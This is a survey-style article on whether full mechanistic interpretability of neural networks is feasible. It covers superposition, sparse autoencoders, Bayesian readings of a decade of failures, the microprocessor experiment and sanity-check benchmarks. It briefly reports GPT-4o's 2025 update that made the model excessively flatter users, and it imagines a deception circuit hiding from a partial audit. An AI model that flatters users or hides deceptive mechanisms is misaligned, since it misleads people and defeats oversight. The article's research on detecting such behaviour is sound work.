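# Criteria for judging that mechanistic interpretability of neural networks is infeasible

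## What full mechanistic understanding means and what it would mean to call it infeasible

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the mechanisms inside the network. Developers design the training procedure but not what the network learns. A language model can translate a contract or refuse a request without anyone being able to say how it arrived at its output. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) repeats Chris Olah's comparison of the work to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program, where the engineer has the machine code and wants the logic behind it. Olah is one of the field's founders.

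Olah and colleagues established the programme in its present form in 2020 with studies of image-recognition networks, and others extended it to language models. Barez, Wu and colleagues report in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that by mid-2024 researchers could extract interpretable components from models with billions of parameters. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka judge that most research addresses only fragments of the goal of reverse-engineering a network. Some researchers take these partial results as a sign that the full goal is infeasible, while others consider them normal for a young science.

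### Weights, features and circuits

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons, usually arranged in layers. Each connection between neurons has a weight, a number set during training and normally fixed afterwards. An activation is the number a neuron produces for a particular input. A neuron with weights 2 and −1 that receives the inputs 3 and 4 computes 2×3 − 1×4 = 2. Many networks then apply a rule called ReLU, which keeps positive results and replaces negative ones with zero, so the activation here is 2. Anyone who has the weights can compute every activation exactly, and can also overwrite one and see how later activations change, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain. The hard part is working out what the numbers mean, not obtaining them.

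A feature is a property of the input, or of the network's own state, that the network represents internally. In an image network, one feature might be the presence of a curve. Many neurons do not correspond to a single feature, although early researchers hoped that each one would. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to pictures of both cats and cars.

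The leading explanation is superposition, the representation of more features than a layer has neurons. Nelson Elhage and colleagues showed in 2022 how this can work, using a toy model. A small version compresses a list of five features, x, into two numbers, h = Wx, and then estimates the original list as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Here W is a table of weights, Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, and b is a set of constants. The features can be drawn as five arrows in a plane, 72 degrees apart. When a single feature is present, its own arrow reads 1, the two neighbouring arrows give a false reading of about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees), and the two far arrows read negative. Adding a constant of −0.31 cancels the false readings, and ReLU sets negative values to zero, so only the right feature remains. But when two features that are not neighbours occur together, both vanish from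 the output and the feature between them appears instead. The packing therefore works well only if features seldom occur together.

Superposition is still a hypothesis in large language models. Barez and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which neurons came to respond to unrelated features even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network meant to undo the packing. Researchers train it to rewrite a network's activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. The activations produced by a photograph of a cat might be rewritten as a lot of "cat", a little "fur" and nothing else. In practice the rewriting is inexact, and the part of the activations it fails to reproduce is called the approximation error.

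A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. For example, neurons that detect curves feed neurons in later layers that respond to more complex shapes. Researchers test such a claim by switching components off, or swapping in activations from a different input, and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. These interventions are the usual way to measure faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation matches what the network does.

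### Grades of understanding

The least demanding grade of understanding is a partial account of one behaviour. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found a direction in language models' activations that steers a model towards or away from refusing a request. This is a real and useful finding about the mechanism, but, as Barez and colleagues point out, it does not show that this direction is the model's only or complete representation of refusal.

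A complete account of one behaviour has to cover everything that produces it. Two scores roughly measure how complete an account is. Necessity is the share of performance that disappears when researchers switch off the circuit the account describes, and sufficiency is the share that remains when they switch off everything else. Suppose a model answers 90% of a set of questions correctly, 9% without the circuit, and 81% with the circuit alone. Necessity is then 1 − 9/90 = 0.9 and sufficiency is 81/90 = 0.9. Even perfect scores would hold only for the tested inputs, since a circuit that is sufficient for those may still miss edge cases or backup pathways.

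Turning a partial explanation into a complete one can take years, even for small networks. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues published an account of the algorithm that small networks learn when trained on the operations of mathematical groups. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that this account was incomplete and offered a different one. In 2025, Wu and colleagues found both accounts incomplete and proposed a broader one that covers both.

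The most demanding grade is near-complete reverse-engineering of a whole network. Bereska and Gavves describe the field's aim as a complete specification of a network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode. With this grade of understanding, one could hope to say that a network does not contain some mechanism. Barez and colleagues illustrate the limits of a partial analysis with a hypothetical safety team that examines 30% of a model's computations and accurately reports finding no circuit for deception, although one may exist in the other 70%.

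A verdict on one grade of understanding mostly does not carry over to another. Researchers can steer refusals with the refusal direction without explaining the rest of the model, so that result would still hold if reverse-engineering the whole network failed. Likewise, fully explaining one behaviour does not show that the whole network can be fully explained. Behaviours share components, and most current circuit methods explain the choice of one token (a word or piece of a word), while many important behaviours unfold over long stretches of text.

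A proof that some important behaviour of a network has no complete explanation would rule out full understanding of that network, because a full account must explain nearly everything important the network does. A failed attempt to explain the behaviour with today's methods would be much weaker evidence.

### Four senses of "infeasible"

The strongest claim is that full understanding is impossible in principle because no adequate explanation exists. This claim needs a condition on what counts as an explanation, because the weights themselves describe the computation exactly. The condition might be that an explanation is far shorter than the list of weights, or that it uses concepts people have. John Hewitt and colleagues raised a version of the claim in 2025 when they questioned whether the "languages" of machines and humans fully overlap. If the two don't fully overlap, some computations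 may have no faithful description in ordinary words.

Showing that full mechanistic understanding is impossible requires a proof, or at least an argument that covers all explanations of the stated kind. Repeated failures to find an explanation are weak evidence, because they would also occur if one existed and the tools were bad. A single fully explained network refutes the claim that no network can be fully explained, but it doesn't show whether larger networks can be.

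In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues call incompleteness, poor scaling and unreliable control open challenges "but not fundamental barriers". Later, however, they suggest that incompleteness may come from a fundamental issue, namely that translating a network's distributed numbers into a model people can read inherently loses information. The two statements are compatible if the loss is tolerable, but they add that nobody knows how much is lost.

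Full understanding might instead be computationally intractable, meaning that an explanation exists but finding it takes more computation than anyone could supply. A hardness proof shows that, as networks get larger, the worst cases come to need more computation than anyone could realistically supply, but it doesn't show whether trained networks are among those cases. Measurements of the computation used on real networks avoid that problem, but they cover only present methods. For example, Barez and colleagues report that training one set of SAE-like tools on a 9-billion-parameter model can take thousands of GPU-hours, and they call scaling to the largest models intractable. A method that needed much less computation would overturn that conclusion.

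A third possibility is that the explanation is too long for a person to hold in mind. SAEs already extract millions of features from a single model. At one minute per feature, a person would need about 16,700 hours, or some eight working years, to read one million of them, without considering any of the roughly 500 billion pairs that might interact. The relevant evidence is the length of the shortest adequate explanation anyone has found, and studies of whether reading it helps people predict the network's behaviour.

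One reply is that nobody holds all of a large software system in mind either, and that teams can divide the work and use summaries and automated tools. Whether this reply succeeds depends on the definition of full understanding. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka require a translation into algorithms that humans can understand. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals. A machine-readable explanation that no person could follow does not meet the first definition but might meet the second.

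Full understanding might also be attainable but too slow or too expensive to achieve before people need it. This is a forecast based on three estimates: how much work remains, how fast it is progressing, and when the understanding is needed. Trends on a fixed measure of progress are directly relevant. Forecasts of AI capabilities are too, so the judgment can change without any new results from interpretability research. Barez and colleagues worry that capabilities are growing faster than the tools for analysing them. Automating interpretability research could change its rate of progress, but people would find the resulting explanations harder to check.

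All four differ from the weaker claim that the work is a poor use of the next researcher's time. A reachable goal can be a poor choice if another project would improve safety more for the same effort, and an unlikely one can be worth pursuing if the benefit would be large enough. The evidence for this weaker claim comes from comparing a method with a baseline, which is a simpler method that does the same job. For example, Barez and colleagues note that plain prompting often steers models better than methods that act on their internals. That is a reason not to spend the next year on those methods for steering, but it is almost no evidence about whether a complete explanation of the model exists.

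Claims about feasibility are easily confused with claims about priorities. In a passage on opportunity costs, Barez and colleagues report the view that complete understanding may be "computationally and methodologically impractical or even counterproductive". "Impractical" concerns feasibility and "counterproductive" concerns priorities, and someone could accept either without the other.

### No agreed definition and no agreed stopping rule

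A stopping rule specifies in advance what result, or how much failed effort, would end a line of research. Clinical trials often have a rule that a committee will halt the trial if interim results make success very unlikely. A stopping rule for interpretability might be to give up on a particular behaviour in a particular model if ten researcher-years produce no circuit with a sufficiency of 0.95 on fresh inputs. Such a rule specifies a grade of understanding, a measure, a threshold and a budget. Failure to find the circuit would justify a conclusion about that behaviour and that budget, but little more.

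The field has no agreed rule of this kind and would struggle to write one because it has not settled what counts as success. Bereska and Gavves's pseudocode standard is very demanding. Sharkey and colleagues' definition can be met either by predicting behavior on arbitrary inputs, which is demanding, or by achieving other practical goals, which is lenient, so a single successful act of steering could arguably count as understanding. Work on AlgZoo, a collection of very small trained networks, uses surprise accounting, which counts both the surprise in an explanation and the surprise that remains once one has it. Barez and colleagues still list as open questions what it means to understand a network mechanistically and whether such explanations have an objective ground truth. They propose measures of completeness and four other qualities, but concede that the thresholds for success may lack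 theoretical grounding.

One of their measures, loss recovery, shows how much room this leaves. Researchers replace part of a network's activations with a reconstruction, for instance from an SAE, and compare the loss (the network's prediction error) with the loss of the intact network and the loss with that part knocked out:

recovery = (loss with reconstruction − loss with part knocked out) / (loss of intact network − loss with part knocked out)

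If the loss is 2.0 with the model intact, 2.4 with the reconstruction and 10 with the part knocked out, recovery is (2.4 − 10) / (2.0 − 10) = 0.95. If a gentler way of knocking the part out raises the loss only to 6, the same reconstruction scores 0.9, even though the remaining gap is still 0.4. An optimist can point to the 95%, while a pessimist can answer that language models of quite different ability may differ in loss by less than 0.4, so the missing piece could be most of what makes the model interesting. There is no agreed threshold for settling this disagreement.

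Researchers who agree that existing explanations of neural networks are incomplete disagree about what to do next. Ambitious interpretability aims at full or near-complete reverse-engineering. Leo Gao defended it in 2025, though he wrote that current tools fall far short of what comprehensive understanding requires. He wants to start with loose measures and tighten them as methods improve. In pragmatic interpretability, researchers accept partial understanding and judge their work by results on concrete problems, including proxy tasks, which are testable stand-ins for goals that nobody can test yet. Neel Nanda and colleagues argued for this approach the same year, saying that research can matter a great deal without full understanding. Ambitious researchers want to keep going because a dangerous mechanism could hide in the gaps, while pragmatic researchers see the gaps as a reason to put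 the effort elsewhere.

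## The 2025 argument that a decade of poor returns is enough

Interpretability has no agreed stopping rule, but critics can point to the time already spent on it. In May 2025, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott wrote in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that companies and research institutes had put talent and millions of dollars into interpretability for more than a decade, and that the returns had been "roughly nonexistent". They recommended putting fewer resources into mechanistic interpretability and assuming, when planning strategy, that it will not work out, but they did not ask researchers to stop exploring it altogether.

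Part of their case is theoretical. They argue that large neural networks are complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracing every molecule. They doubt that anyone could describe a terabyte of weights briefly enough for a person to grasp, and worry that a short description would leave out the unusual cases, where safety problems often arise. But they say these ideas offer only "some intuition", and they rely more on the field's record. They prefer representation engineering, a method Hendrycks helped develop for reading and altering patterns of activity across many neurons without first working out the circuits.

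Similar complaints go back at least to 2023. In *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, Stephen Casper objected that mechanistic research relied on hand-picked examples, toy problems and a lot of expert labour, and that it had not produced tools engineers would choose. That August, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) drew on Casper's critique in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He doubted that listing all of a model's features would reveal whether it was dangerous, since a feature for guns might only mean that the model can recognise guns. He was also concerned that reverse-engineering was so hard in toy cases. In one two-layer model, researchers had refined their hypothesis four times and still recovered only 86% of the loss.

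Casper's and Segerie's arguments were mainly about priorities. Segerie complained, for instance, that 14 of the 16 final projects in a 2023 training programme for AI safety researchers were on interpretability. Richard Ngo replied in a comment on Segerie's post that breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. Segerie later wrote that sparse autoencoders had made interpretability look more feasible to him, though he stood by his view of priorities. By May 2025, Hendrycks and Hiscott were listing sparse autoencoders among the field's failures.

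### Five disappointments

Their list has five items. The oldest is feature visualisation, which they date to 2015. It produces an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron, so that people can guess what the neuron detects. Some neurons seemed to respond to recognisable things such as whiskers, but many responded to several unrelated things, and images that nobody had hand-picked often looked abstract. This is good evidence that single neurons are often the wrong unit of explanation, but much weaker evidence against explanations built from other units. Superposition would be expected to cause this trouble with neurons.

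Saliency maps highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter most to a model's decision. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a finding that the maps barely changed when researchers randomized the weights in layers of the network. A map can therefore look convincing while showing little of what the network learned. But saliency maps don't describe mechanisms, so their failure bears only indirectly on mechanistic interpretability.

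Two of the items concern large language models. In 2023 DeepMind researchers spent months studying how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, does one task, and could only partly explain its behaviour. Sparse autoencoders later did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. The Chinchilla study is evidence about how much work it takes to explain a large model with the methods of 2023. The result on harmful intent, like other comparisons with a baseline, is evidence about which research to prioritise.

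The remaining item is a 2021 study of BERT, a language model that Google introduced in 2018. Hendrycks and Hiscott say that a neuron in BERT seemed to have a clear meaning, but the pattern vanished when the researchers tried a different dataset. Their description is accurate, but the study also includes controls that show why the pattern misled people, and some results that count against their argument.

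### The BERT interpretability illusion

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran 624,712 sentences through the standard BERT model without further training. The sentences came from four collections: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they recorded the 768 final-layer activations, one per neuron, at a special marker token that researchers often use to summarize the whole sentence.

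To guess what a neuron represents, the researchers used the common method of sorting the sentences in one collection by the neuron's activation and reading the top ten. For neuron 221, the top sentences seemed to share a theme within each collection, but the theme differed between collections. The top Quora sentences were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from question-answering passages described dated events such as a 1940 air battle, and those from novels described people taking objects out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

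The researchers then tested whether neurons were special by comparing them with random directions. A direction v is a list of 768 weights, and a sentence with activations x has the score x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + … + x₇₆₈v₇₆₈ along it. For a single neuron, one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. The researchers took the ten highest-scoring sentences for each random direction, and also drew sets of ten sentences at random without using any direction. Two annotators looked for a shared pattern in each set. They knew which collection the sentences came from but not how the researchers had picked them.

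| How the researchers picked the ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron (25 sets) | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction (33 sets) | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| At random (29 sets) | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons. The annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections. So a clear pattern among a neuron's top sentences was not evidence that the neuron had that meaning, or any single meaning.

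Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to the data. Each dataset covers a narrow range of English, and a simple linear classifier could usually identify a sentence's dataset from its activations. Similar sentences also have similar activations in BERT, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to be neighbours and to share a topic. To test this, the researchers compared the distances among top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The overlap between the two sets of distances averaged 0.026 for directions that the annotators had found meaningful and 0.010 for the others. The annotators also contributed to the illusion, since one reported 1.6 patterns per direction and another only 0.56.

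The study also found directions that carry some meaning across collections. For each neuron, the researchers divided the sentences into five equal groups, from lowest to highest activation, and counted how often each of 915 common tokens appeared in each group. Within a single collection, the count rose or fell steadily across the five groups for 23% to 30% of neuron–token pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. About 1.9% of pairs showed a steady trend in all four collections, compared with about one in 13 million expected by chance if the collections were independent.

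These results are strong evidence against reading a neuron's meaning from its top examples in one dataset, but they are little help in judging whether BERT can be understood. Researchers in a slowly improving field would publish a study like this, and so might a few careful researchers in a field where others kept fooling themselves. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended testing interpretations on several datasets, which is an easy precaution.

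### How failed effort changes the odds

A simple probability model shows how much a decade without success should count. Take the goal to be full mechanistic understanding of a large language model, and suppose that it is either feasible or infeasible. If it is feasible, suppose also that each year of work has the same chance of reaching it, and let T be the mean number of years needed. The probability of working for e years without success is then exp(−e/T) if the goal is feasible, and 1 if it is infeasible. Bayes' rule gives

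odds of feasibility after e years = prior odds × exp(−e/T)

The following numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured T. With even starting odds and e equal to 10 years, if T is 30 years, exp(−10/30) is about 0.72, and the probability of feasibility falls from 50% to 0.72/1.72, or about 42%. If T is 5 years, exp(−10/5) is about 0.14, and the probability falls to about 12%.

Both calculations use the same ten years without success. Someone who always expected the work to take a generation should hardly have changed their mind, while someone who expected it to take five years should have become very doubtful. The two sides disagree about T, the time the work should take if the goal is reachable, which cannot be determined from the record alone. Hendrycks and Hiscott never give a value for it. The starting point matters too. Someone who began 80% confident that the goal was reachable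 would still be at 74% with a T of 30 years, but at 35% with a T of 5 years.

Most people are unsure of T, and for them failure is also evidence about T. Suppose someone thinks the goal has a 50% chance of being feasible and that, if it is, T is equally likely to be 5 or 30 years. After ten years without success, their probability of feasibility falls to 30%. If the goal is feasible, the chance that T is 30 years has risen from 50% to 84%, and the expected further wait from 17.5 years to about 26. So failure can be stronger evidence that understanding will come too late than that it will never come.

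Hendrycks and Hiscott's advice is about strategy, for which the chance of success in the next ten years may matter more than feasibility. With a T of 30 years, that chance is 0.42 × (1 − 0.72), or about 12%. With a T of 5 years, it is 0.12 × (1 − 0.14), or about 10%. The two values of T give very different probabilities that the goal is feasible (42% and 12%) but almost the same chance of success in the coming decade. For anyone who started from even odds, no value of T in this model raises that chance above about 17%. A safety plan that needs full understanding within ten years would then be a poor bet, and one can accept that part of the advice without believing that the goal is infeasible. The result depends on the starting odds, though. For someone who started at 80%, the chance could be as high as 38%.

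The model's least realistic assumption is a constant chance of success. Full understanding would probably need several discoveries, each building on the one before. If it needs three equally hard discoveries and the mean total time T stays the same, ten years without success leaves 48% when T is 30 years and 6% when T is 5. People who expect a long job have then learned almost nothing from those ten years, because they should not have expected all three discoveries so early.

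### When the clock started

The value of e is also open to dispute. Hendrycks and Hiscott write both of "more than a decade" and of a decade and a half. Lee Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, dates the field's first wave from about 2012, when researchers set out to show that image networks contained interpretable structure. Olah coined the field's name in 2020, according to *What Is Mechanistic Interpretability*. Elhage and colleagues' toy model of superposition, which prompted the work on sparse autoencoders, dates from 2022. The table shows the probability of feasibility in May 2025 for each starting date, again assuming even odds at the start and a constant chance of success.

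| Start of the clock | Years of effort | If T is 5 years | If T is 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012: first wave of work on image networks | 13 | 7% | 39% |
| 2015: feature visualisation | 10 | 12% | 42% |
| 2020: the name "mechanistic interpretability" | 5 | 27% | 46% |
| 2022: toy model of superposition | 3 | 35% | 48% |

The starting date matters a good deal to someone who expected quick success but very little to others. If defenders reset it with every new method, as they may be tempted to do, no amount of failure could count against the field. It is fairer to judge each new method from its own starting date but give it lower initial odds of success because of the earlier failures.

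In Sharkey's account, the first wave of mechanistic interpretability ended in a crisis over neurons that respond to unrelated things. The second wave, built on sparse autoencoders and similar tools, entered its own crisis in 2025. The unsolved problems he lists include the lack of a satisfactory definition of a feature. He proposes parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights and that each do a particular job. He says the method may resolve the problems in theory but is not yet scalable or robust enough to show this in practice. Someone who had watched the first two waves could reasonably begin with less confidence in this third wave than the first deserved in 2012.

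Calendar years are a crude measure of effort. In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Goodfire guesses that fewer than 150 people in the world work on interpretability full time, and that they have done so for just a few years. Goodfire sells interpretability research, so it has a stake in the field looking young. If the field doubled in size every two years and reached 150 people after ten, the total would be about 420 researcher-years, or 2.8 years of work at full size. If T is five years at full size, even odds would then fall to 36% rather than 12%.

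On those assumptions, three more years with 150 people would add 450 researcher-years, more than the whole previous decade. Failure between 2025 and 2028 would then be stronger evidence than the failure Hendrycks and Hiscott describe. Counting researcher-years can also mislead, because a hundred people trying the same idea do not learn a hundred times as much as one person.

### Related failures and partial successes

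Five failures are much stronger evidence against feasibility than one if the methods failed for unrelated reasons. Suppose each of five methods had a 30% chance of success if the goal is feasible. The chance that all five would fail independently is then 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, and their failure would lower the probability that the goal is feasible from 50% to 14%. If the methods share a flaw and could only succeed or fail together, the five failures count as one and lower it only to 41%.

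The methods on the list have much in common. Feature visualisation and the BERT study both looked for meaning in single neurons. Sparse autoencoders replace neurons with directions, but researchers still explain the network one feature at a time. Hendrycks and Hiscott blame a "flawed foundational assumption", which weakens the case for counting their examples as five separate trials.

They question whether AI reasoning consists of specific processes that a person could grasp at all. If the methods failed because it does not, their failure counts against the whole goal of understanding networks in human terms. If the only mistake was treating neurons or features as the basic units, an approach with different units, such as Sharkey's attempt at parameter decomposition, might avoid it. The five examples do not show which assumption was wrong, because both explanations predict the failures.

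The model above also treats everything short of full success as failure. Researchers have in fact achieved partial successes, such as the refusal direction that steers a language model. A full calculation would multiply the prior odds by

P(the whole record if the goal is feasible) / P(the whole record if it is infeasible)

Suppose the partial successes are twice as likely if full understanding is feasible as if it is not. The probability that it is feasible then rises from 42% to 59% if T is 30 years, and from 12% to 21% if T is 5. But the factor may be close to one, because a network could easily contain a few simple mechanisms that people can find and many complicated ones that they cannot, and researchers would then report the same early successes. Successes that cover a growing share of a network's behaviour would be better evidence, since that share should eventually stop growing if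 the rest cannot be understood.

People also disagree about what counts as success. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes progress in understanding a model from progress in intervening on it, and warns that the second measure tends to displace the first. A sparse autoencoder that loses to a baseline has failed when judged by intervention, but it may still have shown what the model represents. Hendrycks and Hiscott write that no finding has "stood the test of time", but they do not say what a finding would have to do to meet that standard.

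They also do not say how they chose their five examples. The list includes methods that attracted a lot of excitement, which are the most likely to disappoint, and leaves out the small networks that researchers have explained in much more detail. Leaving those out may be reasonable if the question is whether the methods work on the largest models. But a list containing only disappointments cannot show how common they are in the field.

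### The replies

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts of Stanford University answers the objections he often hears, including the claim that interpretability has produced no improvements. He notes that in 2013 Zeiler and Fergus developed a way of tracing a network's decisions and used it to find an image classifier that led the field. He also credits the discovery of induction heads, parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns, with improving a newer family of models.

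If Potts is right about even a few of these cases, "roughly nonexistent" is too strong. But he also chose his examples, and he counts informal study of how networks behave as interpretability. Most of his cases are engineering improvements. They show that looking inside networks can be useful, but provide very little evidence about whether anyone could explain a whole network.

Potts disagrees with those who think interpretability cannot succeed in any meaningful sense. He argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists are not daunted. Goodfire makes a similar comparison and stresses researchers' complete access to the network. That access is a good reason to expect faster progress than in biology, but it does not guarantee an explanation short enough to use. Biology has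 taken centuries and is unfinished. Anyone who takes the comparison seriously should probably choose a large T, which makes a decade of failure weak evidence but also makes success in the next decade unlikely.

On safety, Potts largely agrees with the critics. In 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users excessively. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, found the causes through informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the training and the standing instructions. As far as the public knows, no study of the model's circuits helped. Potts writes that he still has no safety success story to point to. Goodfire, however, uses the same episode to argue for interpretability. OpenAI's expert testers had sensed before the release that something was off, and Goodfire argues that better interpretability tools might have let them trace the cause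 in time. This is a reason to want such tools, but it is not evidence that they can be built.

Potts also says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely on massive adversarial testing of its behaviour in the near term. He would also invest seriously in interpretability over the long term, for when behavioural tests start to fail. Hendrycks and Hiscott would invest less in interpretability, but neither they nor Potts would let a near-term safety decision depend on full mechanistic understanding.

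## The microprocessor experiment and other tests of the methods on systems with known answers

When a method fails to explain a neural network, the network may have no usable explanation, or the method may not work. One way to tell is to run a known-answer test, which applies the method to a system that people already understand or one with nothing to find. Neuroscientists have the same problem with the brain. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the standard techniques of brain research on a computer chip.

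### A chip studied like a brain

J. W. Brown's *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014) had already described a similar thought experiment, in which a neuropsychologist examines a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and concludes that the video card is necessary for the monitor to work. Jonas and Kording carried out real analyses on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped the wiring of its 3,510 transistors accurately enough to simulate it. The simulation let Jonas and Kording read or change the state of any transistor at any moment. They ran it for ten seconds on each of the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

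Engineers understand this chip at every level. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for instance by adding the contents of two registers, which each store one byte. Its arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether any of the analyses would lead towards this description.

To imitate brain damage, Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time to stay on, then checked whether each game still drew its first frame. This made no difference for 1,565 transistors, while for 1,560 it stopped every game from starting. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two of the games and 186 for only one. Each transistor in that last group does part of some simple job, such as an addition, that only one game happened to need. Someone who found the same result in a brain might wrongly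 conclude that some cells are specialised for Donkey Kong.

The other analyses also found patterns:

| Analysis | What it found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their wiring | Several "types", some with recognisable jobs | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Comparing each transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | A strong relationship for a few transistors | The five that Jonas and Kording display have no direct role in setting brightness |
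| Correlating the activity of 64 transistors | Very weak correlations between pairs, but strong coordination overall | The interactions behind this are very simple |
| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms that resemble brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | Several links between regions, but none from the accumulator to the registers in Pitfall | Some of the links are real, but the accumulator does affect the registers |
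| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | Both signals are real, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information |

The analyses found some facts about the chip, but not the organisation that electrical engineering students learn. Jonas and Kording suggest several reasons. Each game uses many parts of the chip at once, so no experiment isolated a single operation. Damaging transistors would have been more informative if the researchers had also controlled which code the chip was running. They also did not look for parts made of smaller parts, or for an adder, which would have been easier to find with a theory that predicted one.

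The methods failed on a system that people fully understand, so a method's failure doesn't necessarily mean that the system can't be understood. This doesn't show that neural networks can be understood, because nobody designs the internal workings of a trained network, whereas a small team designed the 6502 over a few years and deliberately gave it a tidy hierarchy. Jonas and Kording also describe their use of the methods as naive, and a team that spent years following up the clues might have got much further.

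### Networks built around a known circuit

Interpretability researchers can build networks whose workings are already known, as the 6502's are. In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program, such as one that counts how often each token has appeared, into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used in language models. Because the compiler determines what every component does, researchers can run a circuit-finding method on the network and count the components it misses and the ones it wrongly includes.

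Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones, so a method could pass on Tracr and still fail on a real model. In 2024 Rohan Gupta and colleagues released InterpBench, a collection of transformers that are closer to real ones. The researchers choose a circuit and then train a network to contain it. Suppose the circuit adds two numbers and one component should hold the first number. During training, they run the network on 2 + 3 but replace that component's activation with the one it had for 5 + 1. The network should now output 5 + 3, or 8, and training adjusts the weights until it does. Training also discourages components outside the circuit from affecting the output. The finished network has ordinary-looking weights and a circuit that the researchers know.

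Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features, and made each artificial activation by adding up about 20 of them with random strengths. Then they trained four SAE designs on these activations. They gave each SAE a dictionary of the right size and a target of 20 active items, which is information that nobody has about a real model.

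When every feature was equally common, a design called TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three recovered almost none. BatchTopK, for example, found 3 of the 3,200, where a feature counts as found if its cosine similarity to some dictionary item is above 0.8. Yet the three designs reproduced about 67% of the variance in the activations, which researchers would normally consider reasonably good. A researcher who had only BatchTopK might have concluded that the activations contained no such features. TopK's success shows that the features were there and that the other designs failed to find them.

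The second version of the test is harder to interpret. Korznikov and colleagues let the features vary in frequency, from about one activation in 16 to one in 300,000, because features in real models also vary widely. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other designs 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common features. No method recovered the rest, so the test doesn't show whether a better one could. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, so that score can't be used to tell how many features each had missed.

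### Networks that have learned nothing

The opposite test is to apply a method to a network that has learned nothing and see whether the method still produces an explanation. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, did this with saliency maps for image classifiers. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the maps. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images.

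The gradient, the simplest saliency map, measures how much the score for a class would change if each pixel changed slightly. It changed substantially in both tests, as it should. Guided backpropagation is a variant that sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network and gives cleaner pictures. Its maps hardly changed when the weights were random, and they looked like the output of an edge detector, a filter that uses no trained model. Hendrycks and Hiscott's complaint that saliency maps barely respond to random weights is therefore true of only some methods.

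The test may not even be fair to guided backpropagation. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) pointed out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a good map should highlight it for a trained network and might also do so for a random one. They designed tasks where the two maps ought to differ. In one, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained the network to name only the object from one group of categories. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test, highlighting the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for the random one. The ordinary gradient also passed.

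Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the same kind of check on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They trained SAEs on Pythia language models of several sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using the trained model and three random versions at each size. The first random version had the weights the model started with before training. The second had new random weights on the same scale as the trained ones. The third did too, but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the model's input and output. As a control, they also fed the trained model pure noise, drawing new random numbers every time a token appeared.

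They then scored 100 dictionary items from each SAE. A large language model read passages that activated an item and wrote a description of what the item seemed to detect. It then used the description to judge whether markings on other passages correctly showed where the item had been active. The scores for random networks were close to those for trained ones, and both were far above the control. The scores were also insensitive to SAE quality. On the billion-parameter model, very small dictionaries gave clearly worse reconstructions but similar interpretability scores.

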